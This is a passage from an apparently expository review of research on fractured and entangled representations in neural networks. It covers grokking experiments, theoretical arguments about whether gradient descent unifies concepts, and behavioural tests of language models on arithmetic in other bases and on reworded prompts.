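The organizer has to learn too, and this creates a problem. If it learned to reconstruct everything, it would adapt to the main network's messiest activity and the pressure to tidy up would fade. It therefore learns only from the activations that it already reconstructs best:

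L_select = (1 / Km) × Σₖ ‖Mₖ ⊙ (r̂ₖ − rₖ)‖²

Here Mₖ is a list with ones for the m examples with the smallest errors and zeros for the rest. Suppose a map has four pixels, with squared errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 2.0. The main network's loss is the average of all four, 0.8. The loss for an organizer that learns from the best half is the average of only the first two, 0.15, so training doesn't push the organizer to reduce the other two errors.

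Each training step updates the main network while the organizer stays fixed, then updates the organizer while the main network stays fixed. A second version compresses a whole layer's activity on one example, instead of one neuron's activity across many examples.

Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2019 method that also trained an autoencoder on a network's hidden activity and added the autoencoder's error to the loss. That method regularised only one or two layers and learned from all the examples, whereas their own method regularises every layer and learns from selected examples.

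### Tidier butterflies

On the Picbreeder butterfly, both versions produced networks with more symmetric maps than ordinary training did. Many neurons had regular but nearly identical maps with the neuron-by-neuron version, while many showed the butterfly's main shape with the layer-by-layer version.

The published examples are successes, but Sheppard and colleagues say that results were inconsistent. Some random starts led to worse representations, and poorly chosen settings produced pictures that didn't match the target well. They don't report how many runs succeeded. Even the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the ordinary network did. This weakens the comparison a little, because it is easier for a network to stay regular when it reproduces less detail.

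The neuron-by-neuron version also needs far more weights than the entire layered skull network, about 17 million compared with 5,477. It needs so many because it takes in a map of 65,536 pixels and outputs another, each through a layer of 128 neurons, even though its bottleneck is only two numbers wide.

### Grokking

A picture network has no unseen cases, so more regular maps can't improve its answers. To test whether regularity helps learning, Sheppard and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but learns to solve unseen cases only much later.

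Their task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. In one typical run without an organizer, it got at least 99% of the training problems right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then reached 99% at about step 79,000.

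Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a small transformer during this kind of delay. Their network learned addition modulo a number, and it ended up treating the numbers as rotations around a circle. To add a and b, one can turn by an angle proportional to a and then by an angle proportional to b. Full turns make no difference, just as multiples of the modulus make no difference to the answer. The network combined the two angles with identities such as:

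cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Nanda and colleagues found three phases of training. The network first memorised the training problems. The circuit for rotation then formed gradually, while the memorised answers were still in place. Finally, the memorising components were removed. So although accuracy on new problems jumped suddenly, the network had been changing gradually.

Much of this change comes from weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation in which the memorising and generalising circuits compete, and weight decay favours whichever produces the same result more efficiently. This explanation correctly predicted a reverse effect called ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too few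 examples.

Grokking is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the fracture hypothesis. A network that memorizes thousands of answers separately, when one rule would cover them all, is about as fractured as a network can be. Yet gradient descent replaced the memorized answers with a shared mechanism, without any change to the network's architecture or any search for novelty. Because this happened after the network had memorized the answers, it also bears on whether such fractures can be repaired.

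But the hypothesis is only about what training tends to do, and these conditions are favourable. The training data contained half of all possible problems, and a single rule covered every problem. Sheppard and colleagues note earlier work in which the number of steps needed for grokking rose exponentially as the training data shrank. This is consistent with their expectation that fracture is worst where data are scarce.

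### Learning the rule sooner

The organizer made grokking much faster. Sheppard and colleagues applied it either to the transformer's hidden neurons or to its attention weights, which set how much the network uses each symbol in the problem. They ran each variant from eight random starts and recorded when the network first got at least 99% of the unseen problems right.

| What the organizer compresses | Selective | Learns from everything | Never learns | Selective, no weight decay |
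|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | 79,000 | 92,000 | 68,000 (1 of 8) |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 131,000 (1 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 | 66,000 |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 | 16,000 |

Each entry is the median number of training steps, and all eight runs succeeded unless otherwise noted. Where only one run succeeded, the entry is that run's number of steps. The runs in the first three results columns used weight decay. Without an organizer, every run succeeded, and the median was 98,000 steps with weight decay and 1,255,000 without it.

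The best variant was therefore about 12 times faster than weight decay alone, and about 114 times faster than training with neither. But two of its eight runs did not learn the rule within 4 million steps, although all eight ordinary runs did. When the organizer compressed individual neurons without weight decay, seven of eight runs failed. The layer-by-layer variants were slower than the best one but never failed.

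The controls show that selective learning matters, because it beat learning from everything in all four cases. But part of the benefit has little to do with learning what regular activity looks like. In the layer-by-layer cases, an organizer with fixed random weights was faster than one that learned from everything. For a layer's attention weights, the random organizer cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, and selective learning cut it to 13,000. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that even a random bottleneck pushes the network to use a common method for all the problems.

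The reported speedups would probably shrink against a stronger baseline. The researchers chose the strength of weight decay partly because it led to grokking reliably at around 100,000 steps, but they tuned the organizers by trial and error. They also counted training steps, not computation. The dimensions given in the paper imply that the organizer in the fastest variant has about 2.4 million weights, several times as many as the transformer it regularises. The objection about computation hardly applies to the variant that compresses a layer's attention weights, which needs an organizer with only about 400 weights and was still more than seven times faster than weight decay alone.

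### Whether regular activity amounts to unity

These methods reward activity that is distinctive or compressible, but a network could have either without computing each concept once. For example, suppose every neuron in a layer outputs some multiple of x, the horizontal position. The layer's activity compresses perfectly into one number, but no neuron gives the same output for mirror-image positions on the left and right.

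Other measures of smoothness have the same weakness. Sheppard and colleagues mention an undergraduate thesis by Kevin Xu at the University of Texas at Austin, *Measuring and Mitigating Fractured Entangled Representations in Neural Networks* (May 2026), which applies total variation to the activations of image networks. Total variation adds up the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for the fine, erratic patterns typical of the trained skull. It would be useful for detecting those patterns, but it can't detect symmetry. For example, between −1 and 1, the function x rises by 2, and the symmetric function |x| falls by 1 and then rises by 1, so both have a total variation of 2.

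The many duplicate neurons in one of the butterfly networks look like another departure from unity, but they are fairly harmless. Take two copies of the same symmetric neuron:

y = a₁|x| + a₂|x|

With both weights at 1, the output is 2 at x = 1 and at x = −1. If a new example sets the target at x = 1 to 3, one training step of size ½ raises both weights to 1.5, and the output becomes 3 on both sides because both copies are active on both sides. Fracture would require each copy to handle a different side. Duplicates waste space and make any single weight less useful for controlling the output, but they don't necessarily prevent a network from generalising.

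This may be why deleting similar neurons and encouraging similar neurons can both lead to more orderly maps. Whether each neuron captures a regularity of the whole picture matters more than how many similar neurons there are.

Entanglement is a bigger concern with the organizer. In the butterfly experiment, the layer-by-layer version compresses a layer's activity into four numbers. If the picture has more than four features that should vary independently, strong pressure to compress could force some of them to share a number. Modular division would not reveal this problem because it involves only one rule.

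Maps can't settle the question, because they show what a neuron responds to but not what happens when it changes. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) studied methods for extracting features, which are components of a network's activity meant to match known concepts. It reports that most features responded to just one concept, but changing a feature often affected many concepts, even under idealised conditions. Weight sweeps are the corresponding test for image networks. Do and colleagues show some meaningful sweeps for their pruned networks, but Sheppard and colleagues show none for their butterflies.

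Faster grokking is better evidence because it measures what a network can do. However, the networks without an organizer also learned the rule eventually, so the result shows that the organizer speeds up grokking, not that it produces a better final representation. Other interventions also speed up grokking. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2024 method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient and, combined with weight decay, makes grokking about 50 times faster without any term for the representation.

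### Whether open-ended search is necessary

Sheppard and colleagues now think that gradient descent may produce unified representations if a suitable term is added to the loss. Kumar and colleagues never claimed that only open-ended search could produce them, though readers could draw that conclusion from their contrast with Picbreeder.

The evidence supports them on symmetry, since gradient descent can produce largely symmetric maps of a fixed picture. For the car and the cat, it did so without an evolved original to copy. There is much less evidence that it can produce separate controls over individual features, which were the more impressive achievement of the evolved networks.

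The organizer's butterfly networks also still owe some of their success to Picbreeder, because they used the layered design derived from the evolved network, including its depth and mixture of neuron types. Do and colleagues' results suggest that the right depth may be a large part of what is needed.

These results do not refute the claim that conventional training tends toward fracture, because pruning changes the network's design and the organizer changes its objective, and both fall outside what Kumar and colleagues meant by "conventional". The results fit better with Freeborn's view, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026), that training usually finds patchwork solutions first and is under little pressure to unify them once its predictions are good enough. Weight decay, pruning and the organizer each add that pressure, and on this view open-ended search would too.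 The practical question is which of these methods still works when a network has far more than one picture or one rule to learn.

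## Theoretical reasons for and against expecting fracture

Nobody can plot every neuron of a language model over all its inputs, so the case for expecting fracture in large models depends partly on theory. There are several proposed reasons why gradient descent should produce fractured and entangled representations, and some good reasons to expect the opposite.

### What the loss leaves open

The simplest argument for expecting fracture is that a loss on outputs is the same for all networks with the same outputs, whether or not they respond well when part of the network changes.

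In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Marcus Thomas distinguishes observational measurements, which record what a model outputs, from causal measurements, which record what happens after somebody changes one of its internal variables. Two models are observationally equivalent if a reversible relabelling of internal variables turns one into the other without changing any observational measurement. They are causally equivalent if the relabelling also leaves the causal measurements unchanged. Fractured and entangled representations are possible because models can be observationally equivalent without being causally equivalent.

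For example, suppose one model draws an object using two internal variables, its size s and its hue h. Another model stores u = s and v = s + h, and recovers the hue at the end as v − u. If s = 2 and h = 3, then u = 2 and v = 5, and the two drawings are identical. If we then raise the first variable of each model by 1 and hold the second fixed, both models draw an object of size 3, but the hue stays at 3 in the first model and falls to 2 in the second.

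The argument shows that a disorganised representation is possible, but not that it is likely. If two models have the same loss, the loss favours neither. Concluding that disorganisation is likely requires another premise, such as that disorganised solutions are more common or easier to reach. Thomas leaves experiments to future work. The formal account also fits entanglement better than fracture. No reversible relabelling can turn a neuron that computes |x| into a pair of neurons for positive and negative x, because |x| discards the sign.

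In practice, training also narrows the possible solutions more than this suggests. Weight decay favours some solutions over others that produce the same outputs. Two networks that agree on the training data also usually disagree on some other input, so more data can often distinguish between them.

### Learning in the wrong order

Kumar and colleagues suggest a reason why disorganised solutions might be easier to reach. Their argument has four premises:

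1. A language model trains on arithmetic and calculus at the same time.
2. Predicting text about calculus requires some arithmetic.
3. While the model's general arithmetic is still poor, rules of thumb that work only in calculus are a quicker way to lower the loss.
4. Once those rules work, training does little to merge them with the general arithmetic that matures later.

The model would then be left with separate arithmetic for calculus, and perhaps for many other subjects too.

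There is little evidence that order has this effect. Symmetry appeared early in the evolved skull's ancestry, which fits the argument, but this is one lineage, and nobody has bred the same picture with the discoveries in a different order.

Better evidence exists about the order in which language models learn. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), using copies saved at about 20 points in training. The tests included 53 simple tasks, such as turning "write" into "writing", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "write" into "WRITING". The models mostly reached a fixed level of accuracy on the simple tasks before they reached it on the composites built from them. The order was also similar across models, with an average rank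 correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical orders. This agreement across models did not hold when the researchers compared each model with its own best score instead of a fixed level.

So models don't learn everything at once just because their training text is mixed, which weakens the claim that they need an advanced skill before they have learned its component skills. But the results don't show that the advanced skill uses those components. A composite task is harder than each of its steps, whatever mechanisms the model uses. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, it gets both right only about 72% of the time. It would therefore pass an 80% threshold on the separate steps first, even if the composite task used its own copies of the mechanisms for both steps. Liu and colleagues could also use other tasks with similar internal activity to predict how a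 composite task's accuracy would rise during training. Shared mechanisms would explain this, but separate mechanisms can also produce similar activity.

A direct test would be to train two models on the same text until they performed equally well, with one model seeing the arithmetic first. Researchers could then change how each model does arithmetic in one subject and check whether its arithmetic also changes in other subjects.

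The fourth premise is also doubtful, because networks that grok replace separately memorised answers with a shared rule. Kumar and colleagues reply that grokking needs the right weight decay and amount of data, and may be harder when many abilities are developing in the same model.

The researchers don't expect a better curriculum to solve the problem, because someone would have to settle billions of questions, such as whether to teach toasters before ovens. Children avoid some of this difficulty by ignoring calculus until they are ready for it, and people can reorganise what they know without new data. The researchers see no clear counterpart to either ability in today's language models.

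### Counting the organised solutions

Perhaps disorganised solutions are simply far more numerous. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* argues this for a network with W neurons in each of L layers. Imagine a space with one dimension for every weight, so that each point is a complete setting of the network. Some region of this space contains all the settings with low loss, and part of that region contains the organised ones, which Do and colleagues call compositional. They define these as settings in which each neuron takes input from only a small number of others. The quantity of interest is the ratio of the two volumes:

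ρ = volume of organised low-loss settings / volume of all low-loss settings

Suppose the target is built from P basic components, and every low-loss network has to compute all of them. The proof assumes that an organised network gives each component its own neuron in the first layer and leaves the other neurons there inactive. There are W!/(W − P)! ways to do this. It then estimates that there are at least W^(PL) ways to produce the same output if redundant copies can sit anywhere in the network, and that each way takes up at least as much volume as an organised one. Dividing gives:

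ρ ≤ W! / ((W − P)! × W^(PL))

(The inequality in the paper's main text has L − 1 in place of L. That version is weaker, and for two layers it doesn't shrink toward zero as the network gets wider.)

With two components, four neurons per layer and two layers, the limit is 12/256, or about 4.7%. Doubling the width lowers it to 1.4%, and adding a third layer to the original network lowers it to 0.3%. If the argument is right, organised solutions become harder to find as networks get bigger.

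The formula's weak point is its assumption about volume. An inactive neuron's weights can vary more freely without affecting the output than those of a neuron that carries a redundant copy, so each organised solution should occupy more volume than each disorganised one. Do and colleagues argue elsewhere that the loss is flatter around organised solutions, and their measurements support this, which also suggests larger volumes. The true ratio could therefore be much higher than the formula allows.

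Another problem is that the definition, read literally, makes ρ zero for almost any densely connected network. For a neuron in such a network to take input from only a few others, its remaining weights must be exactly zero, and weight settings like that have zero volume. The proof avoids this only by counting inactive neurons, whose weights need not be zero.

The paper doesn't support its further claim that ρ approaches 1 at the ideal width and depth, leaving training no other possible outcome. Its own figure for two components at that point is the 4.7% given above, and an upper limit can't show that a ratio is large anyway.

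The ideal depth for a network with P components is supposed to be the smallest whole number that is at least log₂(P + 1), which is enough layers to combine the components in pairs. The best depth for the skull was 12. By this formula, the skull would need at least 2,048 components, but the evolved skull network has only 23 functions. Perhaps the skull needs a long chain of steps instead of a balanced tree of pairs, but then the formula doesn't apply.

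Finally, gradient descent doesn't pick low-loss settings at random, and Do and colleagues acknowledge that many training runs can end up in a small region. Their toy networks did become less organised as they got wider, so the prediction may be right for some tasks, but the proof doesn't establish it for large models.

### Interference, and a bias toward separation

The same paper offers an argument about entanglement. Suppose a layer with d neurons represents r features, each as a direction in the layer's activity. Two features interfere if their directions aren't at right angles. When r is greater than d, some interference is unavoidable, and the average squared overlap between directions is at least:

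(r − d) / (d(r − 1))

For three features and two neurons, the average squared cosine of the angle between feature directions is at least 1/4, and three directions spaced 120° apart achieve this minimum. When there are no more features than neurons, all the directions can be at right angles. A network that builds its output from a few reusable components needs fewer features, so it has less unavoidable interference.

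The inequality is a standard result called the Welch bound. Training may not keep features separate even when there is room to do so. The argument also conflicts with the one about volume, because a wider layer has more room for separate features. Large models may still have more features than neurons, which is called superposition.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that trained transformers do use the available room to represent factors separately, at least on artificial data. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols and the other two each produced one of four, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. The transformer received each combination as a single arbitrary token, with nothing to indicate that it had five parts.

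To predict the next token, the transformer has to track what it can infer about each process from the previous tokens. Tracking the five processes separately takes two numbers each, or 10 dimensions in total. Tracking all their joint states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. When the processes were independent, the trained transformers used about 10 dimensions and kept each process in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. The results were similar in a larger model with 480 dimensions, which had ample room to track the joint states.

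The researchers then linked the processes so that tracking them separately made predictions less accurate. The transformers still started by representing the processes separately, then gradually added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. This happened without weight decay, so the preference for separation seems to come from the architecture or from gradient descent itself.

This is the best theoretical reason to doubt that conventional training tends toward entanglement. It is less relevant to fracture, because a network could keep a process in its own subspace and still update it with different mechanisms in different contexts. The data were also unusually favourable, with five distinct parts that all mattered at every step, whereas few concepts in ordinary text are so separable.

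### Whether enough data forces a shared rule

The main argument for optimism is that, with enough data, training should find shared rules because they take less capacity than memorising cases separately. Memorising takes more capacity with every new case, while a shared rule takes about the same amount however many cases it covers. A single skull image is far too little data for this argument to apply, because the dense network trained to copy it had plenty of room to encode the skull's two sides separately.

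Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They found that models memorise until this capacity is full and then begin to generalise. By this estimate, a model with 13 billion parameters can store about 47 billion bits. If it trains on a trillion tokens, it has less than a twentieth of a bit of storage per token, so it can memorise only a small part of its training text.

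However, running out of capacity to memorize may not be what triggers generalization. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, their estimates imply that about 55,000 parameters are enough to memorize the training answers. Yet models with capacity to spare often learned the rule without memorizing the answers first.

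They explain this as a race. One contestant is the time a model takes to solve unseen problems, and the other is the time it takes to memorise the same amount of random information. Their formula for the memorising time, in passes through the data, is:

T ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill. A model that the data would half fill needs about 3,100 passes. A model five times as large needs only about 37. Memorising speeds up with size more than learning the rule does, so beyond a certain size models memorise first and generalise later. The size at which the two times cross was a good guide to where this delay began, though not an exact one.

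A larger model trained on the same data is more likely to memorise first, which counts against the view that size alone produces shared rules. But more data helped. Song and Ye predicted that for primes above about 168, which give larger training sets, models of every size would sometimes learn the rule without a delay. At 197 and 199, at least one of the ten runs showed no delay at every size they tried.

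Kumar and colleagues accept that plentiful data may unify a network's representation of a concept, but they argue that this can't help at the frontier of knowledge, where data will always be sparse.

The reply is convincing for new ideas, but weaker for the familiar ones that new work depends on. There are few papers on a new area of physics, but the arithmetic they use appears in many other texts. The model's arithmetic would be worse in the new area only if the model failed to apply what it had learned elsewhere. That could happen, but the scarcity of papers doesn't show that it does.

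### Why the shortest description may not be factored

Some optimists see intelligence as a form of compression, so they think a system that finds the shortest description of its data must have found the structure in it. Kumar and colleagues object that the shortest description of a picture need not keep independent features separate, because allowing for changes not shown in the picture doesn't make the description shorter.

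Compression removes the duplication that comes with fracture, but it can also create entanglement. Suppose a program draws a skull whose eyes and mouth both happen to be 0.3 units wide. The shortest such program stores 0.3 once and uses it for both, so widening the mouth also widens the eyes. A factored program stores the number twice, which makes it slightly longer but allows either feature to be changed alone.

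The conflict disappears when the data include many skulls whose eyes and mouths vary independently. One number can no longer describe both, so the shortest program also represents them separately. Similarly, for the transformers trained on five independent processes, representing the processes separately was by far the more compact option. Compression is therefore least reliable at producing factored representations where the data vary little, which makes topics with little coverage a concern for entanglement as well as fracture.

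Kumar and colleagues find it surprising that Picbreeder produced factored networks without extensive examples of each feature varying. But Picbreeder's users saw many variants along the way that don't appear in the final picture.

### Predictions that separate the two views

Finding unified concepts in well-covered subjects wouldn't decide between the two views, because Kumar and colleagues also consider such concepts possible there. The useful predictions are about what happens inside networks that perform equally well.

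One proposed experiment is to train a network on more and more skulls. If the optimistic view is right, then beyond some number of skulls, changing a weight should usually affect both sides of the face together. If the drawings stayed accurate but most changes still damaged only one side, that would support the pessimistic view. Researchers could also train the network on only the left half of a new skull and see whether it draws a matching right half.

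Another test is to vary the order of the training data. Suppose two models train on the same text in different orders and end up equally capable. If the pessimistic view is right, the model that trained on calculus early should have more duplication in how it does arithmetic. An optimist would expect this difference to fade with further training.

Do and colleagues expect wider networks trained on the same data to be less organised, but Shai and colleagues found the same separation in a model four times as wide. Repeating both measurements on one task would show whether the disagreement is real or comes from using different tasks and networks.

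For language models, the most informative comparison is between common and rare subjects. Researchers could pick a skill that a model performs equally well in both, retrain the model on that skill using only examples from the common subject, and measure how much of the change carries over to the rare one. If representations improve with scale, more of the change should carry over in larger models. Kumar and colleagues would expect the change to remain smaller in rare subjects even in very large models.

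## What the behaviour of large models shows

Theory does not settle whether large models are fractured. Companies seldom let outsiders inspect the insides of their strongest models, but anyone can question them. Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of fracture by asking models to use the same skill in two settings.

### Why matched questions might reveal fracture

Suppose a model can add up pencils but gets the same sum wrong when the objects are chickens. Since the model can evidently add, Kumar and colleagues infer that it uses different mechanisms for the two kinds of object, and that only one of them works properly.

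This inference assumes that the two questions are equally difficult and that the mistake occurs in the addition itself. But a model with a single mechanism for addition could misread "4 geese" as 5. Asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it would calculate 3 + 2 + 5 and answer 10 instead of 9. From the outside, this would look like a faulty mechanism for adding animals, even though the addition was correct.

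Correct answers do not show whether a model's representations are fractured. Kumar and colleagues point out that behavioural signs of fracture become harder to find as models improve, whether or not the fracture has gone. The behavioural argument therefore depends mostly on failures and on ruling out other explanations for them.

### The original examples

GPT-3 gave the correct total of 9 in all three trials when the question was about 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it answered 10 all three times when the question was about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese.

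Three trials are few, but they are enough to suggest that these two particular questions differed in difficulty for GPT-3. If the model had the same probability p of answering each correctly, and the trials were independent, the probability of this result would be:

p³(1 − p)³ ≤ 1/64

They are not enough to show that the animals caused the difference. There was only one question of each kind, and someone who tried dozens of pairs could find a split like this by chance.

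GPT-4 answered correctly every time, whatever the objects were. In one passage, Kumar and colleagues say that such an improvement could come from merged mechanisms or just from better coverage of each case. This is a safer reading than the one they give in another passage, that GPT-4's procedure seems to have become unified.

In the second example, from April 2025, GPT-4o had to replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list of seven and leave the rest alone. It succeeded in all three attempts, but failed in all three when given nearly the same instruction for the words "I am coming for tomorrow that way."

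Those failures look less like fracture when examined closely. In two of the three responses, GPT-4o replaced all four of the right words, so it evidently could find the right positions in a list of words there. Its only mistake in each was changing "am" to "are", which the grammar required because it had replaced "I" with "You" or "We". No ordinary replacement for "I" goes with "am", so the model could not both follow the instruction and write correct English. The numbers posed no such conflict, and a list of unrelated nouns would have been a closer match for them. Kumar and colleagues also see a hint of entanglement between grammar and instruction following, which fits these responses better than fracture does.

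The third example used the image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025. It could draw a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, but it failed in all three attempts to do the same for an ape. Two of the apes had two extra thumbs, and the third held up two hands, each missing a finger and with no extra thumb. This is better evidence of fracture, because the generator could add a thumb to a man's hand. However, the missing fingers suggest that it draws ape hands poorly in general. Comparing these images with a set of ordinary ape hands from the same generator would show how much of the failure was due to the extra thumb.

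OpenAI has long since replaced these models, and Kumar and colleagues expected updates to fix any individual mistake. Their argument holds only if new mistakes of the same kind keep appearing, so larger studies are more useful than individual examples.

### Arithmetic in other bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one of the usual conditions while keeping the procedure the same. One task was addition in a base other than ten. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a total of nine carries over to the next column. To add 27 and 62, one adds 7 + 2 to make nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. In base 10, the answer is 89. A model that had learned addition as one procedure, with the base as a setting, should get both right.

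The table shows the percentage of two-digit sums that GPT-4 got right. In the bottom row, GPT-4 only had to name the next number, as a check on whether it could count in the base.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Prompt to think step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| The same, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
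| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 was far better at addition in base 8 than in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute this to bases 8 and 16 being more common than 9 and 11. They acknowledge that base 9 might be harder than base 10 because its sums more often run to an extra digit, but by that reasoning base 8 should be harder still. Misunderstanding the base explains little of the gap, because the model gave the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time. If GPT-4 had one general procedure for addition and used it reliably, how common a base is should hardly matter. This result is better evidence for separate mechanisms than any of the three original examples.

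Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy at base-9 addition from 38.6% to 88.4% without changing its weights. In base 8, a single example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%. GPT-4 therefore already had most of what it needed to add in these bases but often failed to use it without examples.

Failing at base 9 addition also doesn't necessarily mean that a model's representation of addition is fractured. The model might add only in base 10, but use the same mechanism whether the problem involves pencils, chickens or calculus. Its arithmetic would then be narrow but unified across nearly everything people ask of it.

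The other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4's accuracy at working out a program's result fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when the programming language numbered list items from one instead of zero. On logic problems it fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. However, models that did better under the usual conditions generally did better under the unusual ones too. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models combined some transferable reasoning with procedures tied to familiar conditions.

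Later models have done better. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) included a test with problems in different number bases, and GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, solved all of them.

Some models still do poorly in unfamiliar bases. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open-weight reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a large set of arithmetic problems with numbers of up to ten digits. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but on average the models failed all 32 attempts at 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems. These results differ in operation as well as base, so they don't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar base. Long multiplication takes many steps in any base, and each attempt had a length limit.

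The repeated attempts help in judging the original examples. One small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt but 98% at least once in 32 attempts. A model that answers a question correctly 8% of the time has about a 78% chance (0.92³) of failing three times in a row. Three failures can therefore show that a model is unreliable without showing that it has no working mechanism.

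### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from a public set of school mathematics questions and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, which were consistently less accurate on the new versions. They saw this as a sign that the models' logical reasoning was limited, and Kumar and colleagues cite it as a sign of brittleness.

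Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. Their analysis allowed for some underlying problems being harder than others, because fifty versions of one problem are not independent evidence. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the significant effect in four of those eight models.

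The reasons for the drop seemed to differ between models. The drop disappeared for Phi-2, a small model, when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, which suggests that the problem was arithmetic, not reasoning. For Gemma-2B, another small model, the drop disappeared when the prompt's examples listed the given quantities before solving the problem. Długosz and colleagues thought that only two of the models relied mainly on patterns from their training data.

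This weakens the original result but doesn't reverse it. With 100 original problems and an accuracy of about 80%, chance alone can move a model's score by about 8 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points. Many models also moved in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real drop. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because every model answered the same 100 originals, which may just have been easier than most of their variants.

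The original problems may also have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorized some answers and calculates others uses two mechanisms, but this is a mild fracture if it calculates every unfamiliar answer in the same way.

Some altered problems are harder because they add a step. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compared questions that only change a condition with questions that first require the model to infer something unstated about the original situation. GPT-4o got 93.1% of the first kind right and 68.6% of the second. The extra inference could explain that difference even if the model's representation of arithmetic is not fractured.

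### Reworded instructions

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and on nine variants of each prompt. GPT-5 met the requirements of 95.9% of the original prompts, but it met the requirements of both the original and all nine variants for only 78.4% of them, a relative drop of 18.3%.

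Most of the drop could come from the stricter standard rather than lower accuracy. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten with a probability of 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%, and it did better than that.

Six of Dong and colleagues' nine variants also changed what was asked. Three added a requirement, and three changed the requirement or the task, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. The other three changed only the wording. GPT-5 passed both the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with about 85% if its failures were independent. Its failures therefore tended to occur on the same requests regardless of wording. This pattern could come from a single mechanism with fixed weak spots or from several mechanisms that all did worse on the hardest requests.

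Older and smaller models were much less consistent. A version of GPT-3.5 passed 61.6% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions only 27.9% of the time. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, could fail in many cases where it had succeeded when a limit of 600 words was changed to 610. Dong and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on further variants of the same prompts, and it became steadily more consistent. Training it on general instructions made it slightly less consistent. This fits the idea that models become consistent because training covers more cases, but one small model is weak evidence.

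Wording can also affect a score for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. In another experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues, four DeepSeek models had to solve the second of two unrelated mathematics problems. They solved it 36.2% of the time with a plain prompt and 57.2% of the time with a prompt that included an answer to the first problem. That answer was mathematically irrelevant, but the second prompt also told the models to think step by step. Anyone who overlooked this instruction could easily mistake its effect for evidence of two separate mechanisms.

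Misleading context may interfere with a skill more directly, which would be a sign of entanglement. *Semantic Deception* (2025) describes a prompt that combined an addition problem with distracting words. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 correctly identified the sum as 34825 + 6071, but answered 9496 instead of 40896. This is a single case, and models can also make mistakes with long numbers for more ordinary reasons. They read text in chunks called tokens, so 34825 might be split into 348 and 25, which makes it harder to line up the digits.

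### Tests that could count against the hypothesis

The pattern of a model's mistakes can be more informative than their number. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes research in which models had particular trouble with the middle digits of arithmetic answers. In 23 × 47 = 1081, for example, the last digit depends only on 3 × 7. A rough estimate is often enough for the first digit, but the middle digits require the whole calculation. Errors concentrated there suggest that a model is combining shortcuts, which studies of its circuits can check.

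A similar approach could test for fracture. Suppose a model gets 10% of sums wrong when they involve pencils and 10% wrong when they involve chickens. If a single mechanism handles both and always fails on the same sums, the model should fail on both versions of about 10% of the sums. If two unrelated mechanisms handle them, it should fail on both versions of only about 1%, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

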